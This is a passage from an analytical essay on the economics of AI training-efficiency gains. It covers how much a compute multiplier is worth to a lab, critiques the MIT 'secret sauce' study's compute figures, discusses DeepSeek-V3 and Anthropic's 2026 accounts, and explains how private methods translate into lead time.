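These are only illustrations, because nobody outside a lab knows V, and the lab itself has to guess it. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI companies were not yet profitable, mainly because of research costs, so V has to stand for earnings a lab expects later. V also assumes that rivals' methods stay the same. If rivals have the same idea, competition passes much of the gain on to customers.

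Amodei's numbers allow a rough guess at a. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about 4x a year while spending was rising by something like 10x. If better methods alone caused the rise in spending, a would be 0.62, and doubling m would add $6.5 billion of profit in the example. But cheaper chips, new investors and growing demand also pushed spending up, so 0.62 is probably too high.

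Each 1.2x multiplier cost OpenAI roughly $360 million to $750 million to find in 2024, based on dividing its R&D compute outside final runs by its likely efficiency gains. On $5 billion of R&D compute, the multiplier's value, S ln m, is $912 million, so the search would pay for itself within a year. On final runs alone, the value is $91 million, and the search would lose money unless the gains stayed useful for several years or the runs became much larger. Both have happened to some extent, since labs keep using good methods and their budgets have grown several-fold. The comparison could easily be wrong, because OpenAI's efficiency gain that year is a guess.

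### When a lab cannot buy more chips

The derivation assumes that a lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the price p. If chips are scarce, the lab has to stop buying while another unit of compute would still earn more than it costs. Call that higher amount q. An improvement works like extra compute, so the lab should value it at q instead of p, and a small gain is worth

S · (q/p) · ln m

Suppose a = 0.5 and a lab can get only a quarter of the chips it wants, so it spends $5 billion instead of $20 billion and q is twice p. A 1.2x gain adds about $1.9 billion of profit, compared with $1 billion for a lab that also spends $5 billion but has all the chips it wants. The constrained lab's compute bill does not change, because it was already buying every chip it could get.

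Epoch AI says limited compute restricts how many experiments the frontier labs can run. Palazzolo reported in July 2025, in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals*, that OpenAI and many other firms were sometimes short of Nvidia chips for developing new models. Money doesn't end such a shortage quickly, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. But a lab can apply a better training method to the chips it already has.

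Scarcity also raises the market price, which closes some of the gap between p and q. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so the price a lab pays on a new rental already reflects part of the shortage. A lab with an older contract still pays the old price, so its accounts understate what its compute is worth, and S ln m calculated from them understates the value of a multiplier. For a lab that turns customers away, a reasonable lower limit for q is what a chip would have earned by serving them.

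A shortage of money has a similar effect, and Amodei names money as the only limit on what labs put into smarter models. If a lab's last dollar of compute earns two dollars but investors won't provide more money, an efficiency gain that replaces $100 million of compute is worth about $200 million to the lab.

### Does efficiency raise or lower spending on compute?

A 2x multiplier halves the price of effective compute. If the lab responds by buying three times as much, its spending rises by half. If it buys only 1.5 times as much, its spending falls by a quarter. Spending rises when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% fall in the price raises the amount bought by more than 1%.

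Amodei's claim that labs spend more when their methods improve implies that demand is elastic. He thinks people who expect spending to fall wrongly imagine AI as a product of constant quality that gets cheaper.

In an essay published after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Epoch AI gave two reasons why efficiency should raise spending. Better methods make the largest training runs perform better than developers had expected, making them more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper and better, and if AI can replace other inputs such as human labour, customers will shift their spending towards it. Economists call AI a gross substitute in that case, meaning that its elasticity of substitution with those inputs is above one. If AI mainly complements other inputs, its share of spending falls as it gets cheaper.

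Other commentators, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, had cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI considers this a weak argument. Most studies of energy use today find that efficiency reduces consumption, and better fuel economy in cars mostly lowers costs, though more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Whether efficiency raises or lowers consumption depends on the market, so Epoch AI looks at data on computing.

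The price of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggests that markets had become saturated, since a person with one good phone has little use for a second. In AI, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while training efficiency improved rapidly.

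The AI figures show that any downward effect of efficiency on spending was too weak to outweigh everything else. Epoch AI goes further and takes them as a direct contradiction of the idea that efficiency lowers spending. But spending rose for many reasons, and it might have risen even faster if each model had needed more compute.

### The DeepSeek share-price shock

In the week that DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value in one day, as Hugging Face's *Anthropic CEO* recounts. R1 was built on V3, which had matched or beaten Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute typical of comparable models. Commentators predicted that labs would need fewer expensive chips.

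Amodei called the fall baffling. By his account, V3 was roughly on trend. Costs were falling about 4x a year and V3 was perhaps 2x worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, so a cost about 8x lower would have been normal. He also objected to comparing the $6 million that DeepSeek reported for one training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything, a comparison that makes the same mistake as choosing the wrong S. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion.

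He predicted that labs would apply DeepSeek's methods in runs costing billions of dollars, get better models than they had planned, and keep raising their spending. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills had risen steeply. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5x a year. Chip performance per dollar was improving only 1.49x a year, so spending on chips must have been growing roughly 1.7x a year.

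This refutes the prediction that cheaper training would soon shrink the market for chips, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth. Reasoning models and agents created new demand for compute over the same period, and nobody can observe how much labs would have spent without DeepSeek's methods. The share price is even less direct evidence, since investors may also have worried about Nvidia's profit margins or which AI companies would survive.

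### When spending would fall

Saturation is the clearest case in which better methods would reduce spending. Assume that a lab's possible earnings approach a ceiling M as effective compute E grows:

V = M · E / (E + K)

Let M be the most the lab could earn, E its effective compute, and K the effective compute at which it earns half of M. The lab's best spending is M · E · K / (E + K)², which rises until E equals K and then falls. In this example, then, efficiency gains raise the lab's best spending while it earns less than half of M and lower it after that.

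If M is $10 billion and the lab is exactly at the halfway point, it spends $2.5 billion and earns $5 billion, for a profit of $2.5 billion. A 2x multiplier lowers its spending to about $2.3 billion and raises its profit to about $4.2 billion. The multiplier is therefore worth about $1.7 billion a year, even though the lab buys less compute. So falling compute bills would not show that better methods had become worthless, although S ln m does shrink as S falls.

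The effect on spending also depends on the kind of improvement. Epoch AI's essay distinguishes methods that make the largest models better from those that mainly let more companies reach an existing level. V3's main innovations, such as a way of compressing what the model stores about earlier text, should belong to the first group and encourage larger runs. Distillation mostly belongs to the second, and could reduce spending at the frontier if cheap imitations took the customers who would have paid for the next large model. An inference method that halves the cost of a routine service would also reduce spending if everyone who wanted the service already had it.

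How far spending on compute can rise depends on how much human work AI can do. When Epoch AI wrote its essay, spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% of American GDP and wages were about 60%. Epoch AI argues that if AI could do any job a person can, businesses might spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, a hundredfold increase before any economic growth. If AI stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot, the market would saturate, as the market for phones did.

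Labs may also run out of money before they run out of uses for compute. Capital spending on AI computing had reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2026. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep expanding rapidly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, but that further growth would require an economic transformation. If funding stopped growing while better models were still worth far more than they cost, q would rise above p, and each multiplier would be worth more per dollar of compute. If spending stopped growing because customers had all the AI they wanted, each multiplier would be worth less.

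## How much of the difference between labs comes from private methods

A better method saves a lab compute even if its rivals also have it, but it gives the lab a lead only if they don't. It is hard to tell how much of the leading labs' success comes from private methods, because three kinds of efficiency have similar effects on benchmark scores.

Shared efficiency comes from methods that every lab uses, such as the transformer. If shared efficiency doubles, every lab's effective compute doubles and the labs' ranking stays the same. A proprietary advantage comes from methods that one lab has and its rivals lack. Efficiency also varies between models from the same lab, since one may suit a particular test better or come from a training run that went badly. So if lab A's model matches lab B's with a fifth of the compute, A may have better methods, or its model may be a year newer or have happened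 to turn out well.

### The MIT study

The main attempt to separate the three is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and measures them mainly by MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For a model with score y (corrected for guessing) and training compute C, the study fits

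ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The period effect represents shared efficiency and takes one value for each of three periods. The developer effect captures whatever raises one developer's scores across all periods, and the residual is what the other terms leave unexplained for each model. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

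Dividing an effect by β turns it into a compute multiplier:

m = 10^(effect / β)

The effect for the last period is 0.692, which gives a shared gain of 7.5x over the first period. The table shows the results of the same formula for the ten major developers, each compared with a group of small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they don't include uncertainty in β.

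| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |
| Meta | 4.8x | 1x to 23x |
| Google | 6.2x | 2x to 19x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0x | 2x to 22x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 0.2x to 380x |
| OpenAI | 10.5x | 0.2x to 550x |
| xAI | 13.4x | 0.2x to 950x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 9x to 57x |
| Microsoft | 60.5x | 37x to 99x |
| Nvidia | 61x | 41x to 92x |

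The data don't establish that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are more efficient than small developers. OpenAI is estimated to be 1.2 times as efficient as Anthropic, but the ranges are too wide to tell whether that difference is real.

The study measures how much each factor matters across all the models with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% comes from differences between individual models. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute, period and developer. In smaller subsets of the data, the developer share is as high as 34%.

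Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The equation attributes +2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole rise, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual models.

The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, comes from splitting up each model's score rather than the rise in scores between models. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, but these shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published values fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²² FLOP would lower them to 52% and 81%.

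Private methods matter more among small models. The least compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with shared progress and developer effects contributing about equally. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret methods do more to reduce the compute small models need than to advance the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. Repeating the analysis with a mathematics test gave similar results, with a larger shared gain (11x) and a wider spread between individual models (186x).

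### Errors in the compute figures

The frontier result depends heavily on the compute of one closed model, GPT-4.5. The study uses a figure of 10^27.6, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from a website of estimates. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times less, though with low confidence. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 35% utilization comes to between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷.

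With the lower figures and everything else in the equation unchanged, compute accounts for between 59% and 87% of GPT-4.5's improvement over Llama 2 70B. Compute is still the largest factor, but methods could explain some of the rest.

Llama 2 70B is also a poor proxy for the 2023 frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew between 3x and 23x. The study's figure of nearly 5,000x therefore comes from overestimating the last model's compute and starting from a small model.

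The study's figure for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to be a mistake. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The study's figure is about 18 times too high and matches the result of counting all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's reported 2.788 million chip-hours could not have produced that much computation even at the chips' peak speed.

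This error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. It also undermines the study's main safeguard against bad estimates for closed models, which is to rerun the analysis without the 16 models concerned. In that rerun, DeepSeek-V3 is the best late model, with a score of 73.2%, and the equation attributes 1.5 of its 1.8 log-odds improvement over Llama 2 70B to compute. But V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With that figure, the same equation would attribute about 0.5 to compute, so most of the improvement would come from something else.

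### What the developer effects include

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" for everything that makes a developer efficient, including high-quality datasets, engineering skill and the use of larger models as teachers. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it with that model as the teacher, but the study counts only the compute for the retraining. Microsoft's high score probably comes largely from its small Phi models, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions as an example of how synthetic data can reduce training compute. The two highest figures in the table are therefore weak evidence of how much a lab could gain from a secret training method without a stronger model to use as a teacher.

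Other features of the study tend to make it understate the role of private methods. A developer effect stays the same for the whole period, so if a lab discovers a valuable method halfway through, much of the benefit appears as a difference between its own models. Some of the 41x spread could therefore come from proprietary methods. A lab may also improve its methods while it scales up its runs, in which case the equation will attribute some of the gain to compute. This is the selection problem that Whitfill raised about estimates of yearly progress, and developer effects remove only the part of it that stays constant.

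The shared gain of 7.5x is unstable too. All of it appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Applying the study's formula to its results for major developers alone gives a gain of 2.2x, not statistically distinguishable from no gain. For the major developers' larger models, it gives 51x. The comparison group is small developers, so a method that only the leading labs share could also count as a developer effect.

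The sample of 809 models is less varied than its size suggests, because most are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models and only 122 come from the ten major developers. The study leaves out ten reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use to answer questions. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, although compute remains the largest factor.

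The direction of the frontier result is plausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. But the 80–90% figure depends too much on doubtful inputs to be used as a measurement.

### Why a small share can be worth billions

Even if the study's percentages were exactly right, they wouldn't show that private methods have little value. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the other factors vary. In this sample, the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th, which makes any other factor's share look small.

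Suppose half of the developers have a secret 2x multiplier, and compute varies as much as it does in the study. If compute follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the secret explains only about 2.5% of the variation in effective compute. Yet for a lab that spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute, a 2x multiplier is worth about $3.5 billion a year by the S ln m formula. A secret 1.2x multiplier would explain less than 0.2% of the variation and be worth about $900 million a year.

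Labs that compete for the same customers also differ much less in compute than the models in the sample do. If two labs have equal compute budgets, compute explains none of the difference between them, and a multiplier of 1.2 may decide which has the better model. The study is about why a frontier model beats a small one, but a lab deciding what to pay for a secret wants to know how much it would add to the compute the lab already has.

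### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

DeepSeek-V3 is one of the few strong models whose developer published both its methods and its training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* prices the 2.788 million chip-hours of training at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million of this and post-training for about $10,000. The total excludes earlier research and experiments, and appears to exclude the cost of the R1 reasoning model whose skills DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training.

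DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the model's dimensions that training should take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws. But the calculation covers only the cost of the run, not how good a model other labs could have trained with the same compute.

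Amodei argues that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend at best. He expected it to be eight times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because costs fall 4x a year and he judged V3 to be about 2x worse on the scaling curve. By "2x worse" he means that the American methods of a year earlier could have matched V3 with half the compute used for Sonnet. If the "few $10M's" that Sonnet cost means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper, which is less than the eightfold saving he expected.

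The conclusion depends on both of his assumptions:

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving if V3 was 2x worse | Expected saving if V3 was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 3.2x | 1.6x |
| 4x | 8x | 4x |
| 10x | 20x | 10x |

If the trend is 1.6x a year, V3 was ahead of it, and if the trend is 10x, V3 was well behind. The size of the quality gap is also a matter of judgement. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks, while Amodei, who runs a competitor, said Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. The timing matters less. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay, and at 4x a year, using nine months instead of twelve lowers the expected saving from 8x to 5.7x.

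V3 could have been exactly on trend and still have used methods other labs didn't know, because the trend includes private discoveries as well as shared ones, and DeepSeek could have kept up by making its own. Amodei credits the company with genuine innovations, mostly in engineering, including a compressed store for earlier text and a way of sending data between chips while they calculate. He expected American labs to adopt any of these they hadn't already discovered, but outsiders don't know how many they had.

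DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a company outside the leading labs could train a strong model cheaply in late 2024. This limits how much the leaders' private methods can have been worth at the time, at least on the benchmarks where V3 did well. V3 was apparently much better than many people at American labs had expected.

### What do insiders know?

That last observation comes from Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and talks regularly to staff at frontier labs. He estimates that the private information he would get from working at a lab is about as useful as a crystal ball showing him what he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. The median answer from the staff he asked was similar.

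He thinks labs have few important secrets about algorithms and architecture. His main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that these developers probably used a lot of distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their models' scores are.

The 2.5-month figure measures something narrower than proprietary advantage. It covers only information that would help make AI safe, and Shlegeris ranks algorithms as historically the least important part of that. A training trick could be worth a billion dollars to a lab without helping to make AI safe. Shlegeris is also far better informed than most outsiders, and an employee learns only one company's secrets.

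If efficiency rises 3x a year, a 2.5-month lead in training methods is a multiplier of 3^(2.5/12), or about 1.26. At 10x a year, it is about 1.6. By the S ln m formula, a lab that spends $5 billion a year on R&D compute and always stays 2.5 months ahead would gain between $1.1 billion and $2.4 billion a year. So someone who doubts that private methods explain much of the difference between labs can accept this estimate and still agree that a lab should guard its methods carefully.

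There are also large exceptions to the average lead, and Shlegeris names several. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI had an early form of its first reasoning model, o1, by November 2023 and released o1 ten months later, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $2 million of the new post-training and $20 million of pre-training achieve what used to cost about $200 million. The estimate is rough and varies between benchmarks, but it would make reasoning techniques, which were private for most of a year, one of the very large multipliers.

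### The case for large secrets

Some people with knowledge of the labs think much more remains unpublished. One commenter on Shlegeris's post has the impression that labs keep many trade secrets from public researchers, and that ideas flow between labs much more than from labs to open-source developers. The commenter can't reconcile this with how close open models are to the labs' models, and suggests that distillation may contribute more than people think, that open models may be worse than they look, or that the secrets may not matter much. If ideas mostly circulate among the leading labs, those labs could all be well ahead of the public while having few methods that the others lack.

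*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critique of Steven Byrnes's breakdown of algorithmic progress, compares DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher with Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two families of openly published models from 2023. Gopher matches them on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the benchmark, and the critique found no obvious algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain the gap. Gopher also used the older, inefficient balance between model size and data.

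Byrnes replied that DeepMind may have had better text. Its dataset contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the public dataset used for the other two model families, and far more news. He considers secret methods or better tuning equally possible. Either way, the advantage was proprietary in the everyday sense, but a departing employee could remember a method and not a dataset. One benchmark and three model families are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

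Labs act as if they have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's October 2026 assessment. But the redaction shows only what Anthropic believes about its secrets, and a company may redact too much when doing so has little downside.

### What outsiders cannot observe

Measuring proprietary advantage directly would require knowing each lab's training compute, which the leading labs rarely disclose. According to Analytics Drift (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that developers disclosed the least about the most capable models.

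When a lab discloses nothing, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using models of known size as a guide. The method is reasonable for judging whether a model passes a regulatory threshold, but it can't reveal a proprietary advantage, because it assumes that the lab is about as efficient as the comparison models. A lab with a secret 3x multiplier would appear to have used three times as much compute. When Epoch AI tested the method on DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Across all the tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, larger than most multipliers a lab would find.

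Others have tried to infer the size of closed models from how many questions about obscure facts they answer correctly. One paper estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, but *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* challenged its results and proposed changes to both its questions and its accuracy calculation. Even a correct parameter count would not be enough without the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters active at a time. The difference between total and active parameters explains the 18-fold error for DeepSeek-V3.

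Teacher models also make labs' methods harder to compare. If a lab trains a large model, never releases it and uses it to write training text for a smaller one, outsiders see only an unusually efficient small model. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. Counting it could eliminate a large apparent advantage in methods, but only the lab knows how much compute the larger model took.

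## How a lead becomes revenue, and how long it lasts

A lab with a private multiplier can offer a better model and charge higher prices or win more customers. It can also offer a cheaper model and lower its prices or keep a wider margin. The lab can spend the extra profit on more compute and on the search for the next multiplier. Rivals are catching up in the meantime, so the value of a lead depends on how many months it lasts.

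### What customers pay for

A small multiplier does little for a lab that competes on price. A 1.2x gain lets the lab serve its model about 9% more cheaply, while rivals already offer much bigger discounts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open-weight, and the best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of its price. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, also shows an open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

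Quality can be worth much more than 9%. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes of the financial data company PitchBook, who argues that an expensive model can cost less per completed task because it gets the work right more often. If an attempt costs a, a person's time to check it costs h, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a completed task is

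(a + h) / p

A lead in quality is worth most where mistakes are expensive to find. In a hypothetical example, one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a better one costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking each attempt costs $10, a completed task costs $18.33 with the cheaper model and $14.44 with the better one. If checking is free because a program can test the answer, a completed task costs $1.67 with the cheaper model and $3.33 with the better one.

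Anthropic's prices suggest that many customers will pay more for better models. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that a million output tokens cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1. Stronger models usually cost more to run, so only part of the price difference is profit.

### Anthropic's accounts as a test

Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 and its November amendment are the best public source on how a frontier lab's revenue changes. The table combines figures from Sacra and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from published totals and ratios.

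| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | not given | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to its models falling behind its rivals' in practical quality for a time. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. A slowdown is what we would expect if customers choose labs by the quality of their models. Sacra also reports that many companies buy from both labs and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

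The evidence is only suggestive. Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including a seasonal dip in use and worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion in the weak quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the strong one. Falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth but didn't drive existing customers away in large numbers.

Model quality is also only one reason customers choose a lab. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, came out in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's first equivalent, and that head start was in product design as much as in training. One customer, the legal software company Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered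 its market. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the $17 billion came from better training methods.

In the third quarter, Anthropic turned quality into revenue more successfully than it turned revenue into profit. It blames its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its operating margin, excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Much of what customers paid therefore went to the owners of scarce chips.

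A multiplier is especially valuable in that position because the lab can drop its most expensive compute first. Even at the average price of compute, a 1.2x gain in both training and serving would have let Anthropic do the same work for $1.6 billion less, a saving of nearly three times its operating loss. A gain in training alone would have saved less.

For now, investors rather than customers pay for the growth in Anthropic's compute. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, while $69.8 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the following twelve months. It has signed about $895 billion of commitments in total, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May and a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after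 record IPO* (2026). So a lab currently turns a lead into more compute mainly by persuading investors that the lead will last.

### When every lab has the same method

Suppose two labs sell equally good answers that each cost $1 to produce. If one lab finds a way to produce them for 50 cents, it can charge just under $1, take the other lab's customers and keep almost 50 cents per answer. Once the other lab has the method too, each can undercut the other until the price is close to 50 cents, and customers get nearly all of the saving.

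The leader's margin in this example is the difference between its rival's cost and its own. A shared gain lowers both costs and leaves no difference. But a lab without the method would be spending $1 to make something that sells for 50 cents, so labs have to adopt every shared improvement even though none of them earns an advantage from it. Likewise, if all labs' models improve equally, customers get a better model for the old price.

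In practice, prices don't fall all the way to cost, because models differ and customers have habits and contracts, but they are still under pressure. Anthropic estimates that lower prices for new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 5% of second-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason, and Sacra describes OpenAI's cuts as aggressive.

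### Converting a multiplier into months

If a lab is m times as efficient as a rival, and the rival's efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the rival reaches the leader's present efficiency after T years, where g^T = m. So the lead time is

T = ln m / ln g

Here are the results in months for three of the yearly rates that researchers have estimated:

| Multiplier | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
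|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2x | 17.7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 10x | 58.8 | 25.2 | 12.0 |

The formula assumes that the rival has as much compute as the leader, that its methods improve at a steady rate, and that the multiplier is the same at the scale of both labs. It also assumes that the leader's discovery does not speed up the rival. If the rival can copy the method or train on the leader's outputs, T will be shorter. If the rival has less compute, it will need longer to match the leader's models, even after it has matched the methods.

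T is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current efficiency. If both keep improving at the same rate, the leader will still be T ahead a year later. To maintain that lead, it has to keep finding new private methods, because its current ones don't stay exclusive.

The value of a secret depends on how long the lead lasts. By the S ln m formula, a 1.2x gain is worth $912 million a year to a lab that spends $5 billion on R&D compute. The lab goes on using the method for years, but at g = 3 it is ahead of its rivals for only two months. If it keeps the full advantage for two months and then loses it all at once, the lead is worth about $150 million. If the advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over those two months, the lead is worth about $75 million. These figures are rough because S ln m measures an improvement's effect on profit when rivals don't improve, but the $100 million that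 Amodei mentioned happens to fall between them.

An estimate based on revenue is of similar size. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so a two-month lead that raised sales by 1% would have brought in about $113 million before the cost of serving the extra customers.

A multiplier's yearly value and its lead time both grow with ln m, so its total value grows faster than ln m. At g = 3, a private 2x gain that fades steadily is worth about $1.1 billion to the same lab, more than 14 times as much as a 1.2x gain.

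### Independent discovery and copying

Rivals may find the same method on their own. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes that he thinks labs with more compute probably innovate faster, noting that the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. He also considers why labs with little compute might innovate faster. They have some reason to take risks, since a failed experiment wastes less compute when runs are small and a big saving matters more when chips are short. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

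Copying an advance is quicker than discovering it. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design, not the exact architecture, loss function or training tricks. Within seven months a small academic team had built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's full description. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, though Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took only about half as much compute to train. The academics had reproduced much of the advance, but not all of it, from an outline and the knowledge that the problem was solvable.

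Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and several labs followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

This case tests the lead-time formula. Reasoning techniques were worth roughly 10x, so the formula gives a lead of 25 months at g = 3 and 12 months at g = 10. DeepSeek caught up four months after o1's release, or about 14 months after November 2023, when OpenAI already had an early form of o1. The formula predicted the lead fairly well while the method was secret, but overestimated it once rivals knew the method existed. A lab can therefore lengthen its lead by delaying a release, but it earns nothing from customers from the method during the delay.

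Ho doubts that copying can make up for having only a tenth of the leader's compute. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Labs with more compute also copy smaller labs by reading their papers, downloading their open models and hiring their researchers. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't get everything they need from others.

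### Distillation

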